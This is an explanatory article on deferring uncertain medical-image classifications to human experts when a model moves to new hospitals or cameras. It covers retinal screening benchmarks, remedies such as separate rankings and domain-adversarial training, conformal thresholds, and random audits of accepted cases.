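A hospital can reset a threshold that sends the expert too many or too few cases, but this works only if the model's errors are still among its most uncertain answers. That was not always true on retinal photographs from a new country, where several models were worse at separating diseased from healthy eyes on the cases they were most certain about. For those models, deferring more cases made the accepted answers worse.

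### The task and the photographs

Human graders look for signs of diabetic retinopathy in each photograph and grade it from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Researchers usually reduce this to a yes-or-no label, counting grade 2 or above as diseased, because international guidelines recommend referring patients to an ophthalmologist from that grade. Many papers call such eyes "referable", a term unrelated to whether the model defers the case.

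Most of the evidence comes from four public collections of retinal photographs. EyePACS is from the United States. Band and colleagues used 88,702 of its photographs, and just under 20% of those show disease. APTOS has 3,662 photographs from India, and 41% of them show disease. Many of the collection's photographs are blurred or dim, or have odd effects around the edge of the retina. Messidor has 1,200 photographs from three French hospital departments that used the same type of camera, and it has its own four-step grading scale. DDR has 12,522 gradable photographs from hospitals across China, and 45% of them show disease.

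A move from EyePACS to APTOS changes the cameras and the patients, and it also doubles the share of diseased eyes.

### Early success with dropout

Deferral looked promising in the 2017 study by Leibig and colleagues. They used dropout to measure uncertainty, then simulated deferral by removing the most uncertain photographs and scoring the model on the rest. According to the systematic review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, removing 20% or more of the photographs clearly improved accuracy. Dropout also gave better results than a Gaussian process.

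Britain's National Health Service recommends that retinal screening reach at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Leibig and colleagues exceeded both figures after deferring between 0% and 20% of cases, depending on the network, the task and the dataset. They reported that the benefit carried over to their second dataset, Messidor.

Leibig and colleagues also warned that their score's response to unfamiliar images depended on the task, and said that it could be made more robust. One successful test on French photographs was therefore limited evidence of how well the score would work in other countries.

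### Severe disease that the model had never seen

Band and colleagues built a larger test, the RETINA Benchmark. They compared dropout, deep ensembles and several forms of variational inference with an ordinary single network. They also combined three copies of each Bayesian model into an ensemble. Every method used a ResNet-50. They tried at least 32 settings for each method and repeated the chosen setting six times.

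The benchmark used predictive entropy as its uncertainty score because ambiguous images and disagreement between ensemble members can both lead to errors. It therefore doesn't test deferral by mutual information alone.

One test, called severity shift, used only EyePACS. The researchers trained the models on photographs with grades 0 to 2 and tested them on 3,524 photographs with grades 3 and 4. Deferral worked well for most methods. The dropout model recognised 86.4% of these severe cases as diseased, and 99.5% of the half it was most certain about. For the single network, the figures were 74.4% and 93.2%. One form of variational inference did much worse, at 52.0% and 59.3%.

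A clinic could use a rising curve like the one for dropout to choose a deferral rate that meets a performance target or matches its experts' capacity.

However, every eye in the severity test is diseased, so the models had no healthy eyes to misclassify as diseased, which was the error that mattered most on the Indian photographs.

### From American to Indian photographs

In the other test, called country shift, Band and colleagues trained the models on EyePACS and tested them on 2,929 photographs from APTOS. The table gives the AUROC on all photographs and on those left after deferring the most uncertain 50% or 70%. "Variational inference" refers to the standard version.

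| Method | EyePACS: all, 50% deferred, 70% deferred | APTOS: all, 50% deferred, 70% deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.874, 0.911, 0.949 | 0.922, 0.801, 0.554 |
| Dropout | 0.914, 0.953, 0.974 | 0.940, 0.874, 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.903, 0.917, 0.950 | 0.942, 0.912, 0.674 |
| Variational inference | 0.833, 0.855, 0.882 | 0.914, 0.938, 0.930 |
| Ensemble of three variational networks | 0.854, 0.863, 0.892 | 0.932, 0.949, 0.942 |

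Without deferral, every method in the table did better on APTOS than on EyePACS. Nearly all the methods in the benchmark met the NHS standard on APTOS, while only the dropout models met it on EyePACS. The higher share of diseased eyes in APTOS didn't explain this. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have concluded that the models were ready for use in India.

With 70% of the APTOS photographs deferred, the single network was only slightly better than guessing at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones among the rest. Deferring photographs at random would have left the AUROC at about 0.92. The network's uncertainty scores were therefore worse than random, although Band and colleagues describe random scores as the worst possible.

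The failure was much harder to see in accuracy. The single network's accuracy stayed roughly flat, at 86.2% on all photographs, 87.6% after deferring half and 85.4% after deferring 70%. A working uncertainty score should have raised it well above 90%, as happened on EyePACS.

Deferral with standard variational inference still worked on APTOS, the target data, but a developer would have had little reason to choose that method because it was one of the weakest on EyePACS, the source data. Going by the EyePACS results, the developer would have chosen dropout, which deferred best there but failed on APTOS.

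Band and colleagues also tried choosing each method's settings using 733 labelled APTOS photographs, without training on them. This raised the average AUROC over all deferral rates from 0.80 to 0.86 for dropout, but only from 0.75 to 0.76 for the single network.

The models' uncertainty was not reliably higher on the Indian photographs either. With dropout, a randomly chosen APTOS photograph had a higher predictive entropy than a randomly chosen EyePACS one only 38% of the time, and even with the best method the figure was 52%. A frozen threshold might therefore have deferred fewer photographs than planned, whereas deferrals rose in the hospital studies of the previous section. This is only a guess, because a referral curve doesn't test a frozen threshold, and the number of deferrals depends on how many scores lie above that particular value.

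### Why the most certain answers were wrong

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the country shift test and looked for the cause. Their single network had an AUROC of 0.94 on all APTOS photographs, 0.91 after deferring half and 0.82 after deferring 70%. The decline was milder than in the benchmark. With dropout, the AUROC was 0.96 before any deferral and averaged 0.86 over all deferral rates.

They then examined the entropies of right and wrong answers. When the model missed disease, its prediction was usually uncertain, so those errors went to the expert early. But it called many healthy eyes diseased with high confidence, and some of these wrong predictions were more confident than any of its correct "healthy" predictions.

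The invented example below shows how such errors can produce both the fall in AUROC and the nearly flat accuracy. A model assigns one of four probabilities to each of 1,000 photographs, 600 of healthy eyes and 400 of diseased ones.

| Probability of disease | Healthy eyes | Diseased eyes | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 450 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 260 | 40 |

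On all 1,000 photographs, accuracy is 86% and the AUROC is 0.92, close to the single network's results on APTOS. The most uncertain photographs are the 240 with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. Deferring them raises accuracy to 93% and the AUROC to 0.94.

If the clinic defers more, it next defers the photographs with a probability of 0.05, because 0.99 is closer to certainty. At a deferral rate of 70%, only the 300 photographs with a probability of 0.99 are left. The model classifies them all as diseased and is correct for about 260, so accuracy is 87%, almost the same as without deferral. But the 40 or so healthy eyes have the same probability as the diseased ones, so the AUROC is 0.50.

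This would be a poor result for a screening programme, where the model is meant mainly to clear healthy people without review. At that deferral rate, the model clears nobody, and the expert reads all 560 photographs of healthy eyes that it did not confidently call diseased. The model confidently calls the other 40 healthy eyes diseased, and the expert does not review those photographs.

Mutual information would probably not have solved the problem, since it is also low for confident errors, but Srivastava and colleagues didn't test it on its own.

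### Deferring the same share of each answer

One of their two remedies leaves the model unchanged. It ranks the photographs that the model classifies as healthy separately from those it classifies as diseased, then defers, for example, the most uncertain 70% of each group.

In the example, the model calls 580 eyes healthy and 420 diseased. Keeping 30% of each group leaves 174 "healthy" answers, all with a disease probability of 0.05, and 126 "diseased" answers, all with a disease probability of 0.99. If the rule chooses at random among equal scores, about 4 of the "healthy" answers and 17 of the "diseased" ones are wrong. The 300 accepted cases then contain about 21 errors, compared with 40 under a single ranking. Accuracy is 93% and the AUROC is 0.94.

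The reason is clearest if we write accuracy on accepted cases at coverage c as a weighted average:

$$\text{accuracy}(c) = s_H\,P_H(c) + s_D\,P_D(c).$$

Here P_H is the share of accepted "healthy" answers that are right, P_D is the same share for "diseased" answers, and s_H and s_D are the proportions of accepted cases with each answer. With a single ranking, s_H and s_D change as the clinic defers more, while separate rankings keep them fixed. In the example, "healthy" answers are right 98% of the time and confident "diseased" answers only 87% of the time, and the single ranking ends up keeping only "diseased" answers.

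Srivastava and colleagues prove that accuracy can then only rise as the model defers more, even if its predicted probabilities are badly wrong, as long as eyes with higher predicted probabilities are more often diseased. This condition held for all their models on the retinal data, but they warn that it may fail under a stronger shift.

The remedy improves results by accepting more of the model's "healthy" answers, which were already more reliable. It doesn't make confident "diseased" answers more reliable. In the example, 13% of accepted "diseased" answers are wrong under either rule.

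In practice, the rule uses a separate deferral threshold for each of the model's two answers, set so that the same share of cases with each answer is deferred at the new hospital. This requires collecting photographs there and running the model on them first, but the photographs don't need labels.

### Training on features that do not reveal the source

The other remedy, domain-adversarial training, changes the model itself. It uses labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and it trains three networks together. The encoder E turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. The classifier C uses the features to predict disease. The domain predictor D uses them to estimate the probability that the image came from the target data. The objective is

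$$\min_{E,\,C}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\ell(y, C(E(x)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\log(1-D(E(x)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\log D(E(x))\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled source images. The other two are large when D correctly distinguishes source from target images. Training adjusts D to raise them and the encoder E to lower them, which pushes E to drop features that differ between the two datasets, such as brightness or blur.

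Srivastava and colleagues use artificial data with two features to show why this could help. One feature separates the two classes. The other separates source data from target data, but it is correlated with the class feature within each group, so a classifier fitted to the source data uses both. For the best linear classifier, typical cases of the two classes have log-odds of about −15 and +15 on the source data, but about −27 and +3 on the target data. The classifier is then far too confident about one class and uncertain about typical cases of the other. A classifier that ignores the second feature does not have this problem.

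For the retinal test, the researchers had 733 unlabelled APTOS photographs to train with. They summarised each method by the area under its referral curve, which is the average AUROC or accuracy over deferral rates from 0% to 95%. The baseline was an ordinary vision transformer, a kind of image network. Its AUROC was 0.95 on all APTOS photographs, but the area under its referral curve was only 0.87, so deferral lowered its AUROC on average. The area was 0.96 with separate rankings and 0.98 with domain-adversarial training.

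Domain-adversarial training hardly changed the model's performance without deferral, with an AUROC of 0.95 before and after, but it improved the uncertainty estimates. Calibration error fell from 10% to 4%, and the model confidently misclassified fewer healthy eyes as diseased.

On the source data, however, the area fell from 0.93 to 0.90. A hospital group operating in both countries would have to accept that loss or keep two models.

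The method also has a weakness in principle when disease is more common in one dataset than in the other. If 20% of source eyes and 41% of target eyes are diseased, any feature that identifies disease perfectly also gives some information about which dataset an image came from. Training then pushes the encoder somewhat towards discarding the feature it needs. This evidently wasn't a serious problem on APTOS, but it could be on other datasets.

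### Chest X-rays, and the methods that did not help

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison on two large public collections of chest X-rays, with CheXpert as the training data and ChestX-ray14 as the target. The task was to detect five conditions, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Depending on the condition, 46% to 59% of the training labels were positive, compared with 2% to 12% of the target labels. The labels were also extracted from written reports differently in each dataset, so some probably don't mean the same thing in both.

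The table gives the area under the referral curve for each method, averaged over six runs. The chest X-ray figures are also averaged over the five conditions, and they use balanced accuracy because disease is rare.

| Method | Retinal AUROC | Retinal accuracy | X-ray AUROC | X-ray balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Dropout | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
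| One classifier per class | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Masked-image pretraining | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Importance weighting | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial training with importance weighting | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Separate rankings | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

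Both remedies also helped on X-rays, but not for every condition. Deferral had clearly failed for only three of the five. The gain was largest for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The area rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with separate rankings and to 0.84 with adversarial training. For collapsed lung tissue and an enlarged heart, deferral had already mostly worked, and another method did slightly better than either remedy.

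Contrastive pretraining failed even though it also used unlabelled images from the new hospital, so access to such images is not enough by itself. The network learns to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair. Camera differences help to tell images apart, so this training does not push the network to ignore them. A simple classifier using two summary features could tell EyePACS from APTOS 63% of the time before this training and 74% after it.

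Masked-image pretraining, in which the network fills in hidden parts of an image, did little better on the retinal data and worse on X-rays. Importance weighting gives source images more influence in training if they resemble target images. It failed with the standard learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. A lower rate made it much better on APTOS but clearly worse on EyePACS, so its poor results in the table may be due as much to tuning as to the method.

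Both remedies restored the ranking, at least on these datasets. Because the results come from referral curves, they do not show how a threshold carried over from EyePACS would behave.

### A retinal foundation model

Newer models start from much more training data, which might make them less affected by a change of camera. RETFound is a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many unlabelled retinal images for others to adapt. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, kept RETFound's weights fixed and trained only a small final layer on its features. The version with the highest sensitivity used an approximate Gaussian process as that layer.

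On 366 APTOS photographs, this version missed 3 of 154 diseased eyes and misclassified 30 healthy eyes as diseased. Deferring the 73 photographs (about 20%) with the highest predictive entropy left no missed cases and 14 false alarms among the other 293.

Mardhani also tried lowering the decision threshold to 0.20 instead of deferring. The model again missed nobody, but it raised 67 false alarms and would have sent 221 people to an ophthalmologist. With deferral, 168 people would go, assuming an expert reads all 73 deferred photographs correctly. Deferral therefore avoids 53 unnecessary appointments but requires 73 expert readings. This is probably worthwhile, since reading a photograph takes much less time than examining a patient.

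The model missed none of the 129 diseased eyes among the accepted photographs, but its true miss rate could still be about 2%. The photographs were also validation images, and the study chose this version of the model for its sensitivity, so new photographs from the same source might well give a worse result.

Without retraining, the same model missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes in a set of 1,878 photographs from DDR, and its AUROC was 0.58. Deferring the most uncertain 20% of photographs still left 519 missed cases. Deferring the same number at random would have left about 493, so ranking by entropy was slightly worse than random selection for finding missed disease. Here too, the study set the 20% cutoff using the new data, and it doesn't report how many photographs the APTOS threshold would have deferred.

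Lowering the decision threshold did not help either. At 0.01, the model missed only 10 diseased eyes but classified 1,018 of the 1,034 healthy ones as diseased.

DDR is a harder dataset, but that explains only part of the failure. A variational final layer trained on DDR itself missed 129 diseased eyes. Deferring the 20% of cases with the highest predictive entropy reduced this to 72, while random deferral would have left about 103. Deferring the same share by mutual information left 83.

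The study can't show whether the Gaussian process layer caused the failure, because Mardhani didn't test the plain APTOS-trained layer on DDR. He attributes the result to this implementation, not to the method in general. The AUROC of 0.58 is also far below what other models achieved when moving from EyePACS to APTOS, so it may not be typical of retinal models in a new country. Still, the result shows that even a foundation model with a flawless result on local images doesn't guarantee that deferral will catch missed disease elsewhere.

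## Resetting and checking the threshold at a new site

The remedies a hospital can use depend mostly on the data it has. It can collect unlabelled images within days, and it may already have a rough estimate of how common the disease is. Confirmed diagnoses take longer to collect, sometimes years.

### Resetting the threshold without labels

The quickest remedy is to reapply the capacity rule to the uncertainty scores of recent local cases. This works whether the new scanner has doubled or halved the scores.

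If the threshold is set on 200 local cases, the deferral rate will typically miss a 20% target by about 3 percentage points. The cases should come from consecutive patients, because a collection saved for teaching would probably contain too many difficult images and push the threshold too high.

Resetting the threshold restores the expert's workload but not necessarily the error rate, as in the earlier worked example, and the unlabelled scores don't reveal the remaining errors. If the scores no longer rank images reliably, unlabelled images can still help through the two remedies from the retinal tests, which are separate thresholds for each answer and domain-adversarial training.

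### Matching an assumed prevalence

A hospital that knows roughly what share of patients have a disease can also reset the decision threshold without labels. It moves the threshold until the model classifies that share of patients as diseased.

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, tried this on a public collection of children's chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. The collection's own test set differs from its training set. A simple classifier distinguished images of healthy children in one set from those in the other with an AUROC of 0.90.

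With decision thresholds chosen on held-back training images, the models detected nearly all the pneumonia cases but raised many false alarms. One model detected 99.6% of the pneumonia cases but correctly classified only 62.6% of the healthy children. It therefore classified about 76% of the test images as diseased, although only 62.5% were.

Matching the threshold to an assumed prevalence raised balanced accuracy, averaged over the models, from 0.787 to 0.863. Vangala and colleagues used the test labels to find the best possible threshold, which gave 0.870. Prevalence matching achieved 92% of the possible improvement without local labels.

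The test favoured the method in some ways. The images came from a different part of the same collection, not a new hospital, and the pretrained models still ranked them well, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.97. Vangala and colleagues do not recommend the method as a general rule, because it needs a credible outside estimate of prevalence. If a hospital assumes 20% and the truth is 10%, the model will classify 200 of 1,000 patients as diseased, and at least 100 of those will be false alarms even if it ranks the patients perfectly.

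For a deferral rule based on probabilities, the hospital can correct the probabilities themselves. If diseased patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy ones, then

$$\text{target odds} = \text{source odds} \times \frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)},$$

where π_S and π_T are the prevalences in the source and target data. Suppose prevalence falls from 40% to 5%. A probability of 0.50 becomes 0.07, and one of 0.90 becomes 0.42. Under Chow's rule with an error costing five reviews, the model used to defer the first patient and call the second diseased. It now calls the first patient healthy and defers the second.

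### A corrected rule that released the wrong patients

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar correction on a real deferral rule. Their models predicted whether patients with lung cancer would die within two years. The target data covered 123 patients, 28 of whom died, a lower share than in the source data.

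The rule used conformal prediction sets with a coverage target of 90%. It released a patient without review if the set contained only "survives". Every other patient went to a clinician, including those whose set contained only "dies".

Li and colleagues randomly divided the target patients into three groups 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to estimate the prevalence and shift every patient's log-odds to match it, another 31 to set the conformal threshold, and the remaining 61 to test the rule. The table shows the average results for a model that used clinical data.

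| Rule | Patients sent for review | Share of patients who died that the rule released |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no correction | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, corrected for prevalence | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate threshold for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction cut the reviews by more than half, but the rule then released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The conformal guarantee still held, with 91.7% of sets containing the true outcome before the correction and 91.0% after it. The guarantee allows the sets to omit the true outcome for 10% of patients, and all of those patients could be ones who die. Since 22.8% of patients died, the sets could miss up to 44% of the deaths and still meet the guarantee.

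Separate thresholds protect the patients who die, but each threshold needs enough cases of its own. A 90% threshold for deaths requires at least nine deaths. The 31 patients used to set thresholds included about seven deaths on average, and fewer than nine in 77% of the random divisions. With fewer than nine, the rule includes "dies" in every prediction set, so it can't release anyone. At this death rate, a hospital needs 55 labelled patients to have a 90% chance of getting at least nine deaths. For a condition that affects 5% of patients, it would need about 260 to have the same chance of getting nine cases.

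Results varied widely around these averages because each division split only 28 deaths among three groups. In 5% of the divisions, the corrected rule released at least 77% of the patients who died. With or without the correction, a second model based on features of the scans released about 41% of the patients who died, so the correction was not always the cause.

### Refitting on a small labelled sample

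If the hospital has some local diagnoses, it can choose a new threshold by the same rule the developer used. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, did this for the decision thresholds of models that detect glaucoma in retinal photographs. They trained five kinds of network on each of three public datasets and tested each network on the other two. AUROC averaged 0.913 on the source data and 0.702 on the target data.

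They then labelled 10% of the target images, between 48 and 70 photographs, and chose the threshold that gave the highest Youden's index on them. On the remaining images, specificity rose from 0.506 to 0.670, but sensitivity fell from 0.726 to 0.609. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.616 to 0.639, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.014 to 0.061, so there may have been no real gain.

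More labels hardly improved balanced accuracy, which was 0.645 with 30% of the target images. If the scores of diseased and healthy eyes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.70 limits balanced accuracy to about 0.65 at any threshold. The refitted thresholds were therefore probably close to the best available, and the remaining problem was poor ranking of the images. The pneumonia models gained much more from a new threshold because they still ranked the images well.

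Rahman and colleagues report a fourth dataset, G1020, separately because even networks trained on it could hardly predict its labels. Models trained on the other datasets had an AUROC of about 0.5 on G1020, and refitting changed balanced accuracy from 0.498 to 0.496.

Some of the original thresholds were poor choices. Most networks trained on one of the datasets separated its validation images perfectly, which left many thresholds tied for best. Across all networks, the chosen values ranged from 0.08 to 0.95.

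The pneumonia and glaucoma studies both moved decision thresholds, not deferral thresholds. Ranking also limits what moving a deferral threshold can achieve, but the ranking that matters there is how well the model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The sizes of the gains in the two studies don't apply to deferral. Prevalence matching has no direct equivalent either, because a hospital has no outside source for the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

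The number of labels doesn't carry over either. A hospital that labels 60 local cases and accepts 80% of them has 48 accepted cases. If the model gets all 48 right, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 6%. To claim a rate below 2%, it would need the 149 accepted cases calculated earlier, again with no errors.

### Renewing a guarantee with local cases

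Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, measured how many local cases it takes to renew a guarantee. Their model outlines organs on CT scans. Each organ has its own threshold, which is the probability a point must reach before the model counts it as part of that organ. They set the thresholds on one dataset to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the model would miss at most 10% of an organ on average.

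On scans from another source, the frozen thresholds broke this limit for 7 of the 12 organs. The missed share of the duodenum, for example, rose from 6% to 30%. For two of the other five organs, the threshold was zero, which meets the limit only because it marks the entire scan.

With 25 labelled local scans, new thresholds met the limit for six organs and were still useful, meaning at least half of what the model marked was really the organ. Of the other six organs, one needed about 40 scans, one needed about 80, and four had no useful threshold with up to 100. A guarantee for all 12 organs at once roughly doubled the number of scans required.

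This is far fewer than 149 cases mainly because the guarantee is weaker. With a 10% limit and 90% confidence, the same formula requires only 22 cases without any loss. The choice of statistical bound also mattered, since an older bound needed 30 to 40 scans for the six easier organs.

Setting a threshold on fewer cases can also make it appear to transfer well. When Adhikary and colleagues used 59 source scans instead of 236, typically only 2 organs exceeded the limit on the new data. The smaller sample required wider safety margins, so the model marked much more of each scan. With deferral, the equivalent would be a threshold so strict that the error rate stays within the limit because the expert reads nearly everything.

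Studies with even smaller samples can only suggest that refitting helps. Cif, Demailly and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping*, took a model trained on videos of adults and adjusted only its final decision step, using videos of five children. On seven other children, each assessed for eight kinds of abnormal movement, accuracy rose from 80.4% (45 of 56 correct) to 83.9% (47 of 56).

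### Giving more weight to the relevant source cases

Weighted conformal prediction reuses the labelled source cases, but counts each one according to how common such cases are at the new site. The weight of a case x is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}.$$

*A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) sets out the procedure. For a new case x, each of the n source cases receives the share

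$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

and the new case gets the share that is left. The cutoff q is the smallest score for which the source cases at or below it have a combined share of at least the coverage target. If the new case's own share is too large, the source cases can't reach the target, and the prediction set has to contain every class.

Suppose patients over 70 make up 20% of the source data and 60% of patients at the new hospital. Each patient over 70 then has a weight of 3, and each younger patient has a weight of 0.5. Suppose also that only cases 5 and 8 of the ten invented cases are patients over 70. Without weights, a coverage target of 80% gave a cutoff of 0.61, so patients with a probability of disease between 0.39 and 0.61 went to the expert.

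For a new patient under 70, the two older patients now hold 57% of the share. The cutoff rises to 0.88, and patients under 70 with a probability between 0.12 and 0.88 go to the expert. A new patient over 70 has a share of 23%, which leaves only 77% for the source cases, so all patients over 70 go to the expert. This is reasonable, since the ten cases include two older patients and the model was wrong about both.

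The prediction sets don't limit the error rate among accepted cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) describes a way to write selective risk as an ordinary average. An accepted error counts as 1, an accepted correct answer as 0, and a deferred case as the error limit itself. The selective risk is within the limit exactly when this average is. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) gives a guarantee for selected cases that uses the same weights as above.

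With a deferral threshold of 0.15, the model accepts cases 1 to 7 and gets only case 5 wrong, an error rate of 14%. Case 5 has a weight of 3, as much as the other six accepted cases together, so the estimated error rate at the new hospital is 50% and depends almost entirely on that one patient.

A common warning sign is the effective sample size, which *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) reports alongside its results:

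$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the ten cases it is 100/20 = 5, so the weighting has cost half the data.

### When weighting fails

The guarantee assumes that only the inputs have changed, so identical images must have the same chance of showing disease at both hospitals. This is plausible if the only difference is that the new hospital sees older patients and the image reflects their age. The assumption fails when the graders use a different scale, and it usually fails when prevalence changes, as with the shadow on the chest X-ray in the first section. For this reason, Adhikary and colleagues preferred new local labels to weighting. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives a statistical check of the assumption.

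Every kind of target case must also occur in the source data, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states explicitly. A new camera can easily violate this condition. In practice, people estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell source images from target images, as *COMPASS* (2025) does for measurements of organs and lesions. If the classifier gives an image a probability p of coming from the target data, the image's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). But Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from a chest X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier that accurate would give nearly every source image a weight close to zero, so a few unusual source images would determine the cutoff.

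Errors in the weights reduce the guaranteed coverage. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) proves that the reduction is at most the average absolute error of the weights over the source data. If the classifier in the example estimated weights of 2 and 0.75 instead of 3 and 0.5, the average error would be 0.4, and a guarantee of 80% would fall to 40%, though actual coverage might be much higher.

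Some methods cap the largest weights so that a few cases can't dominate. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), this generally biases the estimated risk. The usual guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a hospital has just one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows how to raise the cutoff so that the guarantee holds for most individual calibration sets, and proves that some of the extra margin needed under shift is unavoidable.

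*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) tested weighting on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that other researchers had collected to match CIFAR-10. Despite this matching, the share of prediction sets without the correct class at least doubled for both models. An unweighted estimate did not reflect any of the increase. Weights based on the model's scores brought the estimate closer in all six settings but left a bias, because predictions with the same score were less reliable on the new photographs.

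*Certify or Refuse* studies how to certify that a model will answer at least a set share of cases while keeping its error rate on those cases below a limit. In 1,024 simulated settings, its method certified both parts of this guarantee in 583 when it had the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had estimated weights. None of these certificates was wrong. When the questions shifted from encyclopedia articles to news stories, the method did not certify any threshold. The paper also proves that if only an upper limit on the weights is known, no method can work for every such shift, however much data it has.

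A hospital could reasonably use weighting to estimate the effect of a known change in its patients. For a new machine, there is better evidence for labelling some local cases.

### Correcting for the machine

If the images differ because of the equipment, the site can try to correct them before the model makes a prediction. A simple method adjusts the colours of each new image to match the average colours of the source images. In the glaucoma study, this raised AUROC on new datasets from 0.702 to 0.755, an improvement in ranking that changing the threshold could not produce. Training with stronger random colour changes worked about equally well. However, both methods lowered sensitivity when the thresholds were left unchanged, so each would also need a new threshold.

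Scanning the same tissue on several machines allows a more exact correction. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) used 48 tissue slides that another group had scanned on five machines, with ten matched regions per slide. A network turns each region into a list of 384 numbers.

A correction trained on pairs of scans of the same region needs only one scan when in use. It compares nine regions of the slide with similar regions from the original scanner, predicts how far the new scanner has shifted a tenth region's numbers, and subtracts that shift. The average distance between a region's numbers on the two scanners fell by 21% to 39% when the training pairs included the new scanner, and by 16% to 26% when they didn't.

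Much simpler corrections did about as well in some tests. For one of the two networks, subtracting the average shift for each scanner reduced the distance by 39%. Hou and Huang did not test whether the correction improves diagnoses, and they note that the features it removes may contain biological information. They also did not test an uncertainty score, so we don't know whether a frozen deferral threshold would work better on corrected scans.

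### Detecting unfamiliar images

A separate detector can look for images unlike the training data, and is most useful when the model is confident on them. In the satellite tests, *Beyond Accuracy* concluded that the models' own confidence could not reveal the shift.

The detector can check each image as it arrives and send unusual ones to the expert whatever their uncertainty score. This might catch a type of tumour that was absent from the model's training data. But it adds work, because people usually set the detector's threshold to flag a small share of ordinary images. Suppose the detector flags 5% of ordinary images and catches 80% of unfamiliar ones. If 20 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, the expert receives 16 of them along with 49 ordinary ones. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) also warns that detectors can mistake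 difficult familiar cases for unfamiliar ones.

Checking a whole batch is easier. The hospital trains a classifier to tell its own recent images from the source images, as Vangala and colleagues did with their test set. The hospital should compare the result with a control, since even two random halves of the same data will differ slightly. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.70 for the test set, compared with 0.54 for two parts of the training data. A clear difference may be harmless, but it is a reason to check the threshold.

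### Reviewing a random sample of accepted cases

After launch, the error rate among accepted cases is hard to follow, because experts normally read only the deferred ones.

The model in the earlier example makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases and defers 200. Experts find that it would have been wrong on 52 of those 200, or 26%. Then a new camera causes 60 more errors, all among the accepted cases with the lowest scores. The selective risk rises from 3.5% (28 errors in 800 accepted cases) to 11% (88 in 800), but experts still find 52 errors in the 200 deferred cases, so every figure the hospital collects is unchanged.

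Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's errors when an earlier decision determined which cases have labels. Their method weights each labelled case by one divided by its chance of getting a label, so every kind of case must have some chance of getting one. A deferral threshold breaks that condition because cases below it never get a label, and no statistical correction can make up for that. The hospital therefore has to send some of these accepted cases to an expert at random.

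If the hospital reviews 100 accepted cases chosen at random, it should find about 3 or 4 errors before the new camera and 11 after it. An alarm set to go off at eight or more errors would catch the change 87% of the time and give a false alarm about 2% of the time. But if the hospital repeats the check every week on a new sample, it has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes an upper limit on selective risk that stays valid however often it is checked, but reacts more slowly to small changes.

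The hospital can review a larger share of one group of answers than another, provided that it corrects for this afterwards. In screening, a "diseased" answer usually leads to further tests that reveal whether it was right, while a "healthy" answer may lead to no follow-up. Suppose the model accepts 100 "diseased" and 700 "healthy" answers. Experts review 50 of the first group and find four errors, and 70 of the second and find one. Scaled up to the full groups, these are an estimated 8 and 10 errors, so the selective risk is 18 in 800, or 2.3%. Without the correction, five errors in 120 reviews would give 4.2%.

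The reader should judge each case before seeing the model's answer, because Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians tend to follow it even when it is wrong.

A hospital that sets a new threshold after an audit needs fresh cases to test it, just as a developer does. If a hospital expects to change its threshold, it should start the random reviews on the first day so that it has labelled cases when it needs them.
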